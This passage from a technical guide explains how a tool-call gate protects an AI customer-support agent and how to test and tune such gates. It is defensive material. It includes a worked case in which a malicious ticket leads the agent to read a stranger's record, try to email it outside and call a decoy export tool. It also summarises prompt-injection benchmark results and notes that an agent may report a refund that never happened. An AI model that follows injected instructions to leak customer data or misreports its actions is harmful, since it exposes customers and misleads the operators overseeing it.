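| `export_customer_table` | Not permitted at this stage; decoy tool | Deny | Another serious alert; session frozen |

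The guessed order number gets past every check, because a customer might quote such a number in a legitimate request. The agent therefore reads one stranger's details. When it tries to email them, the rule on recipients denies the call, so none of the details leave the company. The taint rule alone would have sent the call to a person for approval, and that person might have approved it by mistake.

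The last call shows why the gate should keep checking after the first denial. The session is already restricted to two tools, so the fixed rules alone would block `export_customer_table`. Because the gate also checks for decoys, it raises a second alert and freezes the session. It then revokes the session's credentials and passes the ticket to a person, who can answer the complaint about the parcel.

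Fixed checks settle every call, so the judge model never runs and the gate's own work takes a fraction of a second in total.

### A legitimate refund

Another customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund of 140 euros. The agent does not verify the customer at first. Suppose the model and the judge each take about two seconds per reply.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Delay caused by the gate |
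|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Allow | Milliseconds |
| `search_customers`, for the order number in the ticket | Allow | Milliseconds |
| `issue_refund`, 140 euros | Deny, with a hint to verify the customer first | About two seconds for an extra model reply |
| `verify_customer` | Allow | Milliseconds |
| `issue_refund`, 140 euros | Ask, because the amount is over 100 euros | Until a person answers |
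| `send_email`, to confirm the refund | Allow, after the judge has read the text | About two seconds |

The early refund request breaks the order rule and exceeds the 100-euro limit. The denial takes precedence because it is stricter than a request for approval, so the agent gets the hint immediately and nobody has to review a refund that can't go ahead yet.

Nearly all of the delay comes from the approval. A person might take ten minutes to answer, while the extra model reply and the judge together take about four seconds. For a refund of 60 euros, the customer would wait only those few seconds. The company can shorten the wait by raising the limit or having more staff available.

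The order may also change during those ten minutes, for instance if a colleague refunds the lamp by phone. The gate therefore repeats its fixed checks after approval and denies the call if the money is no longer refundable.

A typo by the customer can cause a further delay. If a mistyped order number in the ticket belonged to another customer, the agent would open that customer's record before finding the right one. The confirmation email would then also need a person's approval, even though it contained nothing about the other customer.

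## Testing and tuning the gates

Before the support company relies on its gate, it needs to test whether every call reaches the gate, how many attacks get through and how much legitimate work fails. It should run most of these tests on a copy of its systems, with invented customers, a mail server that delivers no external mail and a payment service that moves no money.

### From an inventory to enforcement

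1. List every tool and every other route from the agent to an outside effect, such as a scheduled job or a password that works without the gate.
2. Send one permitted call and one forbidden call along each route, and check that both reach the gate and get the right verdict.
3. Replay recorded sessions in log-only mode, where the gate records its verdicts but blocks nothing.
4. Run the agent on legitimate tasks and on attacks in the test systems, with the gate blocking calls.
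5. Turn on enforcement for real customers, one group of rules at a time.

Markus Eisele describes what happens without step 2 in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*. He wanted a coding agent to change source files but not the application's configuration, so he attached a hook to the tool `write_file`. The agent made both of its edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, which the hook did not cover. The edits were harmless and the project's test passed, so he found the gap only by looking at the tool calls. After he extended the hook to four editing tools, it blocked a permitted edit because the arguments did not arrive in the documented format. A forbidden test call through each tool would have exposed the missing coverage, and a permitted call would have exposed the format error.

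Replaying sessions is an easy way to choose a limit. The company's rules restrict the content of each customer search but not the number of searches per session. Suppose it replays 30,000 sessions from the past month. A limit of three searches would have interrupted 240 of them, or eight a day, and a limit of five would have interrupted 30, or one a day. If staff read the 240 sessions and find mostly honest customers with several orders, five is the better limit.

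A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a denial, because the recorded session continues as if the call had run. A live agent might have verified the customer and then completed the refund. The company therefore has to measure the benign task failure rate in step 4, by running the same tasks with and without the gate, several times each.

For the attacks in step 4, the company needs malicious tickets, but it should also send forbidden calls straight to the gate. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a sandbox for browser agents and tests it with scripts that carry out 12 attacker goals directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent. Its developers considered the fixed attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, too weak to challenge a defence. A script that calls `send_email` with an outside address tests the rule on recipients even if the current model would never make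 that call, but it can't measure how often a ticket misleads the model.

### Checking effects instead of reports

The tester should check the payment records, the customer database and the mail server to find out whether an attack or a task succeeded, because the agent may report a refund that the gate blocked, and the gate's log omits calls that bypassed it. If every log records the same identifier for a call, a short program can find the mismatches.

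| What the records show | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The mail server sent a message that the gate's log doesn't contain | The call bypassed the gate |
| The gate denied a refund, but the payment records contain it | The denial didn't stop the call |
| The agent told a customer about a refund that the payment records don't contain | The agent's report is false |
| The gate allowed an email that the mail server never received | The tool failed, so the gate didn't cause the task to fail |

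*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of simulated office tasks, also checks the effects of the agent's actions. For each task, it uses fixed code instead of a judge model to inspect the agent's answer and compare the simulated systems before and after the run, because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

### Attempts, executed calls and completed harm

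Suppose the company sends 100 malicious tickets. In 30 sessions, the model tries to email the outside address. The gate denies 27 of those calls and lets three run, and one of the three emails contains a customer's record.

| Count | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an attempt | 30 of 100 | How easily this attack misleads this model |
| Attempts that ran | 3 of 30 | How well the gate blocks them |
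| Sessions with completed harm | 1 of 100 | The whole system, including luck |

If the company reported only the last figure, a new model that attempted the email in two sessions could make the gate look better even if its rules had become worse. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, separately reports how often attacks succeed and how often the defence neutralizes them, because agents sometimes ignore injected text on their own.

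Published attack success rates don't all measure the same thing. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that WASP has one rate for agents diverted at any point and another for agents that complete the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts every diverted agent as a successful attack. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), attacks in WASP partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish the attacker's task, which WASP's developers called "security by incompetence". A more capable model might complete these tasks.

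Counting only attacks that fully succeed can also hide harm. One attack in AgentDojo tells a travel agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never fully succeeded against GPT-4o, but the model often did one of the two tasks. If it sent only the email, the benchmark recorded a failed attack even though the information had leaked. The support company should count each harmful effect separately.

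An attack can also fail because the agent never read it. In WASP, one task was to post a fixed comment on a reported software problem, which an agent could do without opening the description containing the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) made the wording of the comment depend on the description. A tester should check that the hidden text entered the model's context, and exclude from the count any session where it didn't.

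### What three benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks offer ready-made tasks, but each covers only part of what the support company needs to know. AgentDojo and *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) both test injections, and ASB is built around hundreds of malicious tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service with a language model playing the customer.

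| | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 97 tasks, combined with attacker goals into 629 attack cases | 50 tasks and 400 attack tools in ten settings | 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks |
| A task succeeds if | The answer and the final state are right | The agent used every required tool | The final state is right and, in airline and retail tasks, the agent also gave the customer all the required information |
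| An attack succeeds if | The attacker's whole goal is met | The agent used the attack tool | No attacks |
| Leaves out | Several tasks in one session; attacks that only bias an answer | Whether the tool call did any harm | Resistance to attack |

In AgentDojo, the tools the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. In many of the others, a gate could stop the attack by withholding a tool the task doesn't need. The support agent needs all six of its tools, so its operator should look at the results for that 17% separately.

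A score of zero on AgentDojo is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool's output. This filter reduced attack success with GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. They concluded that the attacks in existing benchmarks are too weak, and also found software bugs and flawed measures of success. They report that adaptive attacks exposed failures that fixed ones had missed, and defences in general tend to score worse against attackers who adapt to them.

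Agent Security Bench assumes that the attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's list. A default-deny gate would block any such tool by name, so a good score would not show whether the gate can stop misuse of an allowed tool such as `send_email`. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that some of the attack tools are harmless, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack. They blame this for most of the 16% attack success rate that remained with their filter.

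The benchmark also shows why a security score needs a usefulness score beside it. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Mixtral had the lowest average attack success rate, 19%, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks. Their combined measure multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed, so Mixtral scores zero.

τ²-bench is the closest of the three to the support agent's work, and several of the gates for customer service used it. Its simulated customers make mistakes, though. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% in the retail setting, with 12% serious enough to be critical, and 16% in telecom, with 6% critical. Some tasks therefore fail whatever the gate does, which is another reason to compare each result with an ungated run. A check of the final database would also miss an agent that read a stranger's record, because reading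 changes nothing. TACT-Bench adds customers who try to talk the agent into breaking policy.

### How much a small test can prove

Suppose none of *n* independent attacks succeeds. The highest true success rate *p* that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in its developers' test, so the true rate could still be about 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attacks without a success, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

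Papers often omit this uncertainty when the count is zero. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an attack success rate on AgentDojo of 4.24% for one model, with an interval from 2.42% to 6.67%, and 0.00% for another, with no interval. The percentages are consistent with 330 cases, so the second model's true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, which they rarely are. AgentDojo's 629 cases come from combining its tasks with only 27 attacker goals. A rule that blocks one way of transferring money will probably block it whether the user asked for a bank statement or a bill payment. Similarly, testing 100 rewordings of one malicious ticket provides much less evidence than testing 100 independent attacks.

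When the company changes a rule, it should run the same tasks before and after and look only at those whose result changed. If the change made no real difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to get better or worse. The chance that all *m* of them would move in the same direction is:

2 × 0.5^*m*

With three changed tasks this is 25%, so the result could easily be luck. With ten it is 0.2%.

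### What stricter rules cost

In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured how a gate's strictness affects safety and useful work. They replayed recorded sequences of calls through simulated tools, without a language model. They made 20% of eligible calls unsafe, for example by pointing a file operation outside the working folder, and in most runs they also made some tools fail. Each of five rule sets, from no rules to the strictest, went through 45 runs.

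| Rule set | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Checks on the format of arguments | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Plus lists of allowed and denied tools | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Plus limits on argument values, calls and cost | 60% | 7% | 13% |
| Plus approval for risky calls and removal of secrets from output | 68% | 7% | 7% |

Nearly all the protection and most of the lost work came from the limits on values, calls and cost. Completed tasks fell from 16 of 45 to 6, a drop that chance would produce only 0.2% of the time. The strictest set reduced them further, to 3, but that drop and the extra protection could both be due to chance. Sigdel and Baral recommend adding the limits before anything else and keeping approval for a few high-risk operations.

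The zero result for format checks is odd because the planned unsafe calls included arguments of the wrong type, which these checks should catch. The tool lists may have failed because the unsafe calls used permitted tools, as in the malicious ticket example.

The experiment probably overstates how much work a real agent would lose, because a replayed script can't read a denial message and try something else. In the airline study by Reddy and colleagues, a live agent completed more tasks with a gate than without one. The experiment also simulated the approvals, so it doesn't measure how people would have answered.

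The leaked-secret detector found 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of its detections was correct. A gate that blocked a call at every detection would mostly block harmless calls.

### Letting a model write deny rules

Writing a new rule after each failure takes time. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this work in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* with HARD, a system that improves a defence over several rounds.

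1. The agent runs a set of training attacks, and a judge model identifies those that succeeded.
2. Another model, the router, decides whether each failure calls for a deny rule or for a new instruction in the agent's context.
3. A third role, the evolver, writes the rule or instruction, and the next batch of failures already takes it into account.

A deny rule in HARD consists of tool names, text patterns for the arguments, a message to return and a note of the failures that prompted it. A rule that is too broad would block honest work, so HARD has several safeguards:

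- If the router's confidence in a deny rule is below 0.55, the failure leads to an instruction instead.
- The evolver must first identify the call that did the harm and the part of its arguments that made it dangerous. If no call did the harm, it writes no rule.
- It may not base a rule on details of the test, such as a folder that harmless tasks also use.
- It must consider whether the rule would match a harmless task and, if so, narrow it.

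Most of these safeguards are instructions to a model. HARD doesn't try a new rule on harmless tasks before adopting it.

Ruan and colleagues tested HARD with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, on attacks held out from training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, from the paper's main results. The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for some of these tests, such as 6.7% instead of 13.9% for poisoned memory.

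| Attack | No added defence | Deny rules only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Instructions hidden in content | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill or plugin | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Request that an attacker refines after each response | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
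| Harmful goal spread over several requests | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

The deny rules helped most against poisoned memory and did little against hidden instructions, the attack that most concerns the support company. In the test with goals spread over several requests, HARD wrote 97 deny rules in five rounds. The attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the training set but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new attacks, or two fewer successes out of 83. Ruan and colleagues conclude that such rules can block the attacks they came from while adding little protection against new ones. In one case, an attacker wrote a command differently and none of the 18 rules then in force matched it.

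More of these spread-out attacks succeeded against both kinds of defence together than against instructions alone. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the deny rules handled failures from which the system could otherwise have derived a broader principle.

Which model writes the rules also matters. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, the success rate of poisoned-memory attacks fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of legitimate work completed during those attacks also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still scored 94.9% on 25 harmless tasks without an attack, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

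The support company could use a model to draft rules, but it should replay each draft on recorded sessions, test it on attacks and tasks that the model did not use to write it, and have a person approve it. That person should read the rule itself, because the model drafted it from a transcript that may contain an attacker's text.

### Keeping the rules current

HARD keeps every deny rule it has written, and a team that adds a rule after each incident will also accumulate them. A rule becomes stale when something it depends on changes:

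- **The tool.** An update renames an argument, so a deny rule no longer matches or an allow rule blocks everything.
- **The business.** The company raises its refund limit to 150 euros, but the gate still asks for approval at 100.
- **The model.** A new model makes different mistakes, or finds permitted sequences of calls that the old one never used.
- **The cause.** The payment service now refuses duplicate refunds itself, so the gate's check adds only errors of its own.

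To notice such changes, the company can store each rule with its reason, an owner, a call that must trigger it and a similar call that must pass. It can then run these calls after every change to the gate, tools or model, and repeat the full set of tasks and attacks when it changes models. It should also add every call the gate wrongly blocked and every attack it missed to the tests, while keeping some cases out of tuning.

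A rule that has blocked nothing for a year may still be useful. For example, the rule against emailing an outside address may have nothing to block until the first malicious ticket arrives. The company should remove a rule if the tool it covers no longer exists, if another control reliably blocks the same calls, or if blocking legitimate calls does more harm than the rule prevents. If a rule often blocks legitimate calls but guards against a serious loss, the company should narrow it instead.

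Before deleting a rule, the company can switch it to log-only mode for a few weeks, as long as another control prevents the same harm in the meantime. If the log contains a call that only this rule would have stopped, a person should review that call before anyone deletes the rule.
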